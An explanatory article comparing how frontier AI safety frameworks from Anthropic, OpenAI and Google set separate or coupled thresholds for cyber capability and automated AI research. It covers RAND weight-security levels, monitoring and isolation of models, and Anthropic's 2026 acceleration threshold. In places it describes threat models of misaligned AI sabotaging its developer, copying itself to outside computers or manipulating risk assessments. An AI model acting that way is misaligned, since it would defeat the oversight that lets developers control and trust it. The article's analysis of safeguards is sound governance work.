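# Coupled and separate thresholds for AI research and cyber capability in frontier safety frameworks

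## What a capability threshold is, and how two thresholds can be separate or coupled

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, links levels of capability to safeguards and decisions. The developer describes in advance what a dangerous model could do, tests its own models for those abilities, and commits to protective steps if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework, and all three watch in particular for the ability to attack computer systems and the ability to automate AI research. Most of their rules deal with one ability at a time, which raises the question of whether these rules underestimate the danger of a model that has both.

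METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published frameworks. They began as voluntary promises, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. Each company still sets its own thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes minimum thresholds common to all companies, points out that California penalises a developer only for breaking its own framework.

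### What a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that, once a model reaches it, calls for stated safeguards or a stated decision. Companies could use other kinds of threshold instead. A compute threshold counts the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure, though more computing power does not always bring more danger. A risk threshold limits the likelihood or size of the harm, which is very hard to estimate. An outcome threshold describes a particular disaster and is based on how much the model helps someone cause it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an association of AI developers, describes capability thresholds as the most common choice for cyber. They are a compromise, because capability is more closely tied to danger than computing power is and is easier to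 measure than risk.

Each threshold is based on a threat model, which describes how a capability could lead to a catastrophe. Companies set a high bar for what counts as catastrophic. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's law sets a much lower bar of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

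When a model crosses a threshold, the company may tighten security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, to prevent theft. It may limit use by training the model to refuse certain requests or by checking who its customers are. It may monitor what users ask for and what the model does inside the company. It may also hold back a release or stop development altogether. Before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, METR found that all twelve frameworks included limits on deployment and eleven included provisions for weight security, but only nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The response can also depend on the threshold's level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at its lower level, High, and stops development at its upper level, Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

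Safeguards also differ in what they are meant to prevent. Refusals and identity checks guard against misuse, which is harm that people do with a model. Closed test environments and monitoring of the model's actions guard against misalignment, which here means harm that a model does by acting against its developers' intentions. Weight security helps with both, because it protects the model from thieves, who could remove any safeguards trained into it, and makes it harder for the model to copy itself to outside computers.

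### From test results to a decision

No test shows directly that a model has reached a threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the work of Google DeepMind, describes how the company gets from test results to a decision. Staff run "early warning evaluations", tests built around specific threat scenarios, and give the model extra tools and computing time so that they do not underestimate it. Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level to flag that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the alert threshold, staff, with outside experts where needed, judge how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan. Most plans consist of safeguards, but if the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may only move the alert threshold. Once safeguards exist, the company assesses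 the remaining risk, supports its assessment with a safety case (a structured argument that the risk is acceptable), and submits the matter to an internal governance body. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

The gap between the alert and the critical level provides lead time, the time between a warning that a threshold is near and the moment its safeguards must work. Lead time shrinks when progress speeds up, so Google allows for testing more often or moving its alerts if that happens.

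People make these judgments, often on thin evidence. One of the better public cyber tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a model that completes the whole attack in two runs out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from roughly 3 to 56 per cent. The score also depends on how much computing the testers allow the model, and it has kept rising as they allow more, without levelling off so far. For AI research, a company can also draw evidence from its own work. Google expects no outsider to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does, so it may use its own rate of progress as a sign of what its models can do.

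### RAND's security levels

The usual reference for protecting weights is a scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND. Theft matters so much because it undoes most other safeguards. The thief runs the model without monitoring or restrictions. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money, data and computing power, but running a stolen copy takes little. RAND estimated the cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

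RAND interviewed 32 experts and then compiled 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defined each security level (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Some of the measures |
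|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted "spray and pray" attacks (OC1) | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals (OC2) | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Access to weights only through a restricted interface; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
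| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Weights on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND offered the measures as a starting point and warned against reading them as a compliance standard. Google accordingly adopts the goals of the levels but not the lists of measures, and it concedes that RAND did not design the scale with AI research in mind. RAND's experts largely agreed about the first two levels, but agreed less at each higher level. A few thought that SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top state's best effort. RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a first revision of a standard for that level, but building a data centre that meets it is a much larger task.

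Cyber capability and AI research both complicate the use of this scale. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the 2024 report's lead author, expects AI models to strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If he is right, a defence that is sufficient against criminals today may not be once they have a better model. AI research raises a different problem, since much of its value lies outside the model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers techniques and design know-how, which are held in source code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a brief conversation. RAND proposed a second five-level scale for them.

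### Why cyber attack and AI research

Cyber attack has its own thresholds because AI could change both who can attack and how often. The Frontier Model Forum finds that companies have converged on two worries: a model that lets people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that runs a whole attack with no human involved. A skilled human team can work on a limited number of targets, but an automated attacker could work on many at once without stopping. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days, software flaws still unknown to the maker, as a marker of serious danger. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws, so a safeguard that blocks it also hinders defence. Setting a cyber threshold therefore involves guessing whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

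AI research is a more unusual entry on the list because a model that writes better training code does no direct harm. METR describes the danger as capabilities, including harmful ones, growing or spreading faster than oversight and safeguards can follow. Anterola and colleagues treat automated research as having no harm pathway of its own but making other pathways worse. Misuse becomes harder to contain if defences lag behind each new model, and loss of control becomes more likely if the new models are harder to understand. They do not try to model the resulting harm, on the ground that nothing like it has ever happened. Companies disagree about whether automated research is a danger in its own right. Meta mentions it only as an "enabling capability" that its testers should allow for when they examine a model for other dangers.

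### Six ways to relate two thresholds

If automated research makes other dangers worse, a company may question whether the research threshold should stand alone. It has at least six options. This classification is provisional and was made for this comparison; no company sorts its own rules this way.

Two thresholds are *fully separate* when reaching one changes neither the level nor the safeguards of the other. One team could handle cyber and another AI research without needing each other's results.

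Separate thresholds can also lead to *shared safeguards*. OpenAI requires the same standard of security for model weights at its High level for cyber and its High level for self-improvement, its name for automated AI research. The thresholds are still separate because what the company must do for one capability does not depend on the other. But the second threshold takes less work to meet than the first, because some of the safeguards are already in place.

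Under a *conditional trigger*, a company must apply safeguards for one capability only if the model also has a second, because some capabilities are considered tolerable on their own. OpenAI has such a rule for "long-range autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long plan without human direction. If a model has this ability and is also at High or above in one of the main categories, OpenAI requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. A company could likewise require the full set of cyber safeguards only for cyber-capable models that can also do AI research.

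Under a *joint trigger*, the company sets a second, lower threshold for each capability and applies safeguards when a model passes both lower thresholds, even if it has reached neither ordinary threshold. This makes sense if moderate ability in both areas is as dangerous as high ability in one.

With an *upstream trigger*, reaching one threshold, usually AI research, also calls for protection against many other dangers, on the theory that a model able to speed up AI research will soon lead to models with the other abilities. Google comes close to this when it describes machine-learning research as a cross-cutting risk factor, and when it justifies its recommended security partly by what someone who stole the model could go on to build. Amazon defines its AI research threshold in terms of the weapons and hacking methods that automated research might yield. The coupling runs in one direction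 only, so passing the cyber threshold adds no requirements for AI research.

Finally, a company can make *one overall risk judgement*: estimate all the harm that a model might do and compare the total with a single limit. Anterola and colleagues show what the arithmetic would look like for misuse. For each attack pathway they take

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success,

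first with AI and then without it. The difference is the harm that AI adds on that pathway, and the differences add up to a total.

The method is attractive but does not yet cover AI research and cyber capability together. Anterola and colleagues leave AI research out of the sum and instead propose a threshold of progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They also use a different unit of harm for each domain, so a company that wanted to add deaths from a pathogen to dollars lost to hacking would first have to decide how to convert one into the other. And a plain sum over pathways leaves out the effect of one capability on another unless someone includes it in the figures. The companies are some way from having such figures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the published policies, gives OpenAI zero on stating its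 risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. For now, an overall judgement means experienced people weighing everything they know, which may well catch the combined effect of the two capabilities but is hard for an outsider to check.

### Four cases and a harder fifth

The table applies each rule to the same models to show how the rules differ. "Cyber set" and "research set" mean the safeguards a company attaches to the cyber and AI research thresholds. In the conditional trigger row, the cyber set is assumed to apply only once the model is also capable of AI research. The joint and upstream triggers supplement ordinary thresholds.

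| Rule | Neither capability | Cyber only | Research only | Both | Just below both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully separate | Nothing | Cyber set | Research set | Both sets | Nothing |
| Shared safeguards | Nothing | Common part and cyber extras | Common part and research extras | Common part once, and both extras | Nothing |
| Conditional trigger | Nothing | Nothing | Research set | Both sets | Nothing |
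| Joint trigger | Nothing | Cyber set | Research set | Both sets | Both sets |
| Upstream trigger | Nothing | Cyber set | Research set, cyber set, protection against other dangers | The same as for research only | Nothing |
| Overall judgement | Probably nothing | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Depends on the estimate | Possibly safeguards |

A model with strong cyber skill and little talent for research exposes the conditional trigger. Every other fixed rule gives it the cyber set, and the conditional one lets it through. So a call to "couple" the thresholds could come from someone who wants more caution or from someone who wants less, and the word does not tell you which. Compared with full separation, the joint trigger is stricter and this conditional trigger is laxer. (A conditional trigger can also be strict, if the company keeps both ordinary sets and reserves an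 additional one for models that have both abilities. Everything depends on whether the condition is attached to safeguards that would otherwise be due anyway.)

When a model is good at research but poor at hacking, the upstream trigger is the more expensive rule because the company pays for protection against attacks the model cannot yet help with. In return, the company gains lead time. That lead time is worth the money if cyber skill follows soon after research skill, but not if it takes years to follow or has already arrived.

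In the column for both capabilities, every fixed rule applies both the cyber safeguards and the research safeguards to the model, so full separation does as well as the joint trigger. A trigger determines when safeguards are required and for which models, but not what they contain. If the combination of capabilities creates a danger that neither set of safeguards addresses, applying the two sets earlier will not remove it, and the company would have to write a further set for the combination.

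Real frameworks can have more than four cases. OpenAI's has two levels for each of the two abilities, so a model can be below High, at High or at Critical on each, which makes nine combinations.

The last column shows the hard case, a model that testers place slightly under both the cyber and AI research thresholds. Four of the fixed rules require nothing of it, although it may be more dangerous than a model that is just over one threshold and very weak at the other ability. Because a ten-run test has a wide margin of error, the model may already be over one of the thresholds. Alert thresholds reduce the problem. At Google, such a model would probably have set off an alert for each ability, and experts would be looking at it. But they would be assessing how close it is to each critical level, and Google describes its safeguards as those needed for each specific level by itself.

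Only the joint trigger and the overall judgement apply to this model, and both have drawbacks. Lower thresholds cover more models, including harmless ones, and every extra safeguard slows legitimate work, especially in cyber defence. The company would also have to decide where to set the lower thresholds, although it can barely measure whether a model has reached the higher ones.

### The argument against separate thresholds

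The claim that separate thresholds underestimate the risk needs three premises, and it fails if any one of them is false.

The two capabilities arrive together, meaning close enough in time that the safeguards for the first are not yet secure when the second appears. If models became expert hackers years before they could do AI research, or the reverse, a company would have time to deal with the first capability and revise its framework before the second appeared.

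Together they are worse than the sum. One can write the risk from a model with both abilities as

risk of both = risk from cyber alone + risk from AI research alone + interaction,

where the interaction is the part that exists only because the two are present together. The premise is that the interaction is positive, and large enough to matter next to the other two terms. It could be zero. It could even be negative, if a model that speeds up AI research also speeds up the building of defences.

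The case for a coupled threshold depends on existing safeguards not fully covering the added risk from combining the two abilities. A company with separate thresholds must already apply two sets of safeguards to a model with both abilities, and some of these, most obviously weight security, protect against several dangers at once. The combination must therefore create a danger that gets past both sets, or one that causes harm before either set is required. Otherwise, a coupled threshold adds cost without reducing risk.

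## Anthropic: a threshold for automated research and none for cyber

Anthropic's policy works much like an upstream trigger. Once AI automates research or greatly speeds it up, Anthropic recommends protection against catastrophic harm of any kind. The policy has no separate threshold for hacking, so a model that got much better only at cyberattacks might not cross any of the policy's thresholds.

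Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and rewrote it completely in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July and seems to have still been current in mid-November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on Anthropic's stock-market filings, reports that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page at that time was a risk report from August.

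### Four thresholds, with plans and recommendations

Anthropic lists four thresholds in a table. For each one, it says what it plans to do itself and what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve present protections, such as screening of requests, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and weight security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
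| AI can stand in for the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses, and propose ways for governments to detect and respond to such threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, with security at roughly RAND's SL4 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the systems' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
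| Automated research in key domains | Ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, alignment assessments, in-house attacks on its own safeguards, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering all users, state-backed teams, company insiders and the AI systems themselves, with security at roughly SL4 |

Anthropic now commits to only one of the two columns, its own plans. It writes of the recommendations in the other column that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

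Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is strongest for measures that would delay training, and weaker for measures such as screening requests for help with cyberattacks, which a company can do without falling far behind.

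Anthropic does not explain in the policy why the table omits cyber, but its definition of catastrophe suggests a reason. The policy covers the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's Senate Bill 53 sets a far lower threshold, which a cyberattack could easily meet by causing a billion dollars of damage without destabilising the world. Anthropic handles laws like this in separate compliance frameworks, so any cyber tier it keeps to satisfy California belongs there. The missing row shows only that the voluntary policy has no cyber threshold.

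### From two research levels to one

The 2023 policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model's ability to spread copies of itself and keep them running without human help, but none for AI research. In October 2024 Anthropic changed this threshold to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, because it no longer believed that the ability, at the level first described, called for stronger safeguards. In the same update it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that rapid and unpredictable advances might outpace its ability to evaluate new risks, and that a model that could automate AI research might soon automate research in other fields.

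In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level by fully automating entry-level AI research work. It would reach the upper level by dramatically accelerating the rate of effective scaling, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. Version 2.2 kept both levels and set no threshold for cyber operations, which Anthropic committed only to keep assessing.

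The lower level soon became hard to apply. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, fell short. But it admitted that confidently ruling the level out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It therefore wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible way to deal with a model close to a threshold, because the company does the safety work without first having to decide whether the model has reached it.

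The rewrite came two weeks later, and the current table has no threshold for entry-level research. The row on misaligned AI now covers much of what that threshold covered, since Anthropic had always seen sabotage from inside the company as the main danger at the lower level. Even so, a company that measures only dramatic acceleration has less warning than one that also looks for the automation of junior staff. Anthropic acknowledges in the table that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with milder safeguards, may be sensible.

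### What counts as reaching the research threshold

The remaining threshold concerns research in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons or AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models' strengths and is easier to assess. It will consider the threshold met if either of two tests, here called the substitution test and the acceleration test, is passed.

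Under the substitution test, Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The cost limit matters because a model that matched the staff at a hundred times the price would change little, since the company could not afford to run many copies. Requiring the models to replace all of these staff makes the test very demanding, because models that did nine-tenths of the research would still fail if people had to do the rest.

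The acceleration test is meant to catch partial but already powerful automation. For the test to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the normal rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

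Doubling the rate of progress means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. Anthropic gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. The combined effect, or effective scale-up, is

3 × 3 = 9.

A second normal year multiplies this by nine again, so two years of normal progress come to

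9 × 9 = 81.

A developer that doubled its rate of progress would therefore achieve an 81-fold scale-up in one year, not an 18-fold one. Progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a yearly scale-up of 9 to the power of *r*, so one and a half times the normal rate gives a 27-fold scale-up.

AI can improve algorithms much sooner than it can build data centres, so in this example the extra progress from automated research would have to come from better algorithms. If computing power kept growing threefold a year, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year, equal to three normal years of progress, to reach the 81-fold total.

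Anthropic warns against confusing a doubled rate of progress with doubled researcher productivity, since doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double its output. The wording in version 3.0 allowed both readings. A company whose researchers each get twice as much done could still be far from the threshold.

Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with two baselines: the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Progress must be twice as fast as both. If the expected rate were a 9-fold scale-up a year but Anthropic had once kept up a 12-fold rate, the bar would be 144-fold. This prevents the company from declaring an acceleration merely because it picked a slow period as its baseline. It also makes the result depend on history that is open to dispute, because an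 earlier speed-up can raise the baseline only if AI did not cause it.

Version 3.4 clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed if AI did a great deal of the research but the overall rate of progress stayed constant or fell. Suppose that chips became scarce and that, without AI, the yearly scale-up would have dropped from 9-fold to 3-fold, but automated research kept it at 9-fold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, since a 9-fold scale-up equals two successive 3-fold ones. The threshold would still not be crossed, because progress would be no faster than before.

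Its reasoning is that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then improve their successors even faster. If other causes keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, there is a good argument that progress will continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

The acceleration test makes sense for predicting a runaway process, but it is less convincing for deciding how well to guard a model. In the example, AI accounts for half of the company's progress, and a thief with plenty of chips might get a real acceleration out of the same weights. The substitution test would not necessarily catch such a model either. Anthropic could therefore have a model that was excellent at both research and hacking without either ability reaching a threshold, because the acceleration test measures how fast the field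 is moving rather than what one model can do.

### How far the research threshold protects against cyberattacks

Anthropic justifies its threshold for automated research partly on the grounds that automated AI research alone could speed up progress until "all of the threats listed above (and more) develop very quickly". The listed threats are chemical and biological weapons and sabotage by misaligned AI, so cyberattacks are covered only by "and more".

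Cyberattacks are still covered, because the recommendations in the automated research row are broad. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold should be able to argue that no user or group, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its model weights. In the row on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends a similar argument about those weapons only. A developer arguing about catastrophic harm in general would have to consider every route to it, including an attack on a power grid or a financial system.

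The developer should also be able to show that malicious employees with the highest level of access could not do serious harm. Anthropic says the developer should control the chief executive's access too. It notes that staff often use internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products, and that an insider might modify a model. This is a marked change from version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers Anthropic's standard security had to stop.

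The developer should argue that nobody has trained the AI systems, on purpose or by accident, to have dangerous goals, or that the systems are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic wants very high standards of evidence for this argument, because by this stage AI systems might be doing much of the analysis behind the developer's risk assessment and might be able to manipulate it.

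If Anthropic had committed to all of this, the research threshold would be a full upstream trigger, and it would make a separate cyber safeguard unnecessary for any model that came after it. But these are recommendations. The company's own plans at the same threshold are narrower:

- It will fund unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched them by April 2026.
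- It will log all critical work on AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with its published principles for Claude.
- It will assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.
- It will become better at finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes together.
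- It will report on all of this, with review by at least one independent expert party.

The security research and the logs would help against anyone trying to steal a model, including a thief who wanted it for hacking. The search for jailbreaks is the only item aimed directly at misuse by customers, and in practice it has concentrated on safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal for this search in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. Anthropic tested its automated system by comparing it with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. The work is useful, but it gives little evidence about how well the company can stop a determined customer from using Claude to break into computers.

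Reaching the research threshold triggers a few firmer commitments. Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable". If a risk report covers such a model and the public version omits important information, the report must undergo a full external review. Anthropic also promises to delay development and deployment, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It must then wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can already make that argument, and it must match their standard. These delay rules resemble a conditional trigger whose condition is the behaviour of competitors, and a model's cyber skill does not affect them.

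### When cyber skill rises alone

A threshold for automated research gives lead time only for dangers that arrive after automated research, and dangerous hacking capability may arrive before it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 9 November Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and made Mythos available only to vetted organisations, through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic was therefore checking who could use a model for cyber work before it announced that it had met the research threshold.

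Vetting customers is a reasonable safeguard for cyber capability, which defenders need as much as attackers do. But Anthropic's voluntary policy sets no threshold for when a model's cyber capability requires vetting, or for when Anthropic may open the model to everyone. Outsiders can see that access is restricted, but they have no rule to check the restriction against.

Risk reports could fill part of the gap. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. In each report, the company must analyse at least the threats in the table of thresholds, assess overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. It can also cover cyberattacks and consider what a model with several dangerous abilities could do. The policy thus combines an upstream trigger with an overall risk judgement. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy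 normally make the final decision.

Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment or automated research. The second is when it has an internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any it has analysed. A large increase in cyber capability alone is not one of the listed cases.

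For a public release, the wording still allows Anthropic to count a model as significantly more capable because it is much better at hacking. The system card, the technical document that comes with each release, would presumably describe the improvement. The wording is narrower for internal models. Anthropic would not have to publish an extra analysis of such a model or include it in the next risk report unless it decided that better hacking also increased the risk of misalignment or automated research. Yet an internal model could still attack computer systems or be stolen.

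Cyber capability is most likely to come under Anthropic's framework through the misalignment threshold, which applies to systems with wide access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act independently and in secret. Hacking skill would help such a system do damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, spends more than sixty pages on this danger. It argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring, closed environments and weight security would probably limit the harm from misaligned behaviour inside the company. An improvement in cyber skill could weaken some of those claims and oblige Anthropic to revise them. That revision would address the risk of a model hacking on its own initiative, but not the risk of a customer asking it to hack.

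### Reaching the threshold in November 2026

The research threshold has had its first real test. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced a speed-up in 2025, but believed that its models had since become a key factor in keeping progress fast. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, according to thezvi's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

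Outside reviewers found the August decision closer than it had appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted copy and other private data, agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted copy. In Anthropic's example, that would be a scale-up of about 76-fold, compared with the 81-fold that counts as double.

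No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to separate those two numbers. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, read the same findings and wrote in a comment quoted by thezvi that the threshold looked as if it had been crossed. The disagreement is unsurprising because a company has to compare an uncertain rate with an uncertain baseline and then decide how much of the difference to attribute to AI.

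Anthropic next addressed the matter in the documents it filed before selling shares to the public. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* dates the first public filing to 26 October and the first amendment to 2 November. In the October version, as Zinner quotes it, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the November amendment, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that the company had not yet found that any current model met the threshold.

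On 10 November, in a second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner, who wrote the article with a bot as co-author, quotes the passage, and Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, citing Gizmodo, gives the same sequence of events. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

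The two statements are compatible because a doubling that Anthropic expects can meet the acceleration test. Allowing this makes sense because a company that waits for benchmark scores will act late. The scores show how fast research was going when the company built the models it has just tested. But outsiders cannot check the decision. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from describing, and in the filing Anthropic does not say which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report on where the company stands against its policy.

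Anthropic's research threshold is awkward to couple with any other because the company can meet it without having a model that does. The usual argument for coupling concerns one model with two abilities. Anthropic has now declared the research threshold met for its work as a whole, while the cyber skill that might increase the risk belongs to particular models. To write a joint trigger, Anthropic would first have to decide which models the research condition applied to: every model it uses in research, the next generation, or only a model that could pass the substitution test.

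The same problem affects the commitments Anthropic already has. External review becomes compulsory when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, and Anthropic has not said that it has such a model. Its promise to delay while in the lead also covers a model it will develop imminently, so that promise could apply sooner, but it requires clear evidence that no competitor is close. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News reports that Anthropic has told investors it is still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies, and that it is considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over the development of its models.

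On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. He said that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and better security for the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay will last longer if Anthropic is not satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Better weight security would also protect the next model's hacking capabilities from theft, whether or not that was part of Anthropic's aim.

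In the same essay, Amodei called on governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Anthropic made a similar promise on its own in version 2.2, but withdrew it in February, arguing that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe.

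## OpenAI: parallel levels for cybersecurity and self-improvement

OpenAI rates each of its frontier models separately for cybersecurity and for self-improvement, using its High and Critical levels for both. Because both ratings describe the same model, OpenAI could easily write a rule that combines them, whereas Anthropic would first have to decide which of its models the research threshold covers. OpenAI has no such rule, and neither rating formally affects the other, but in its safety reviews since the summer of 2026 it has moved towards judging each model as a whole.

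The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI last revised in April 2025. The company announced another rewrite in August 2026 but does not seem to have published it by the end of November, so the 2025 text still applies. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework's mix of automated tests and expert reviews.

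### How OpenAI defines the four levels

OpenAI tracks an AI capability only if it can measure the capability and describe how that capability would lead to severe harm. The harm must also be beyond what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three capabilities that qualify are cybersecurity, self-improvement, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

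Self-improvement was part of a broader category called model autonomy until 2025. OpenAI then made it a separate category because a sudden acceleration in AI would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to reverse, and because self-improvement needed different tests. The rest of the old category, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, became two "research categories", which OpenAI studies but does not divide into levels.

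According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability could introduce unprecedented ones.

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It can do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that are useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if, with tools but without human intervention, it can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

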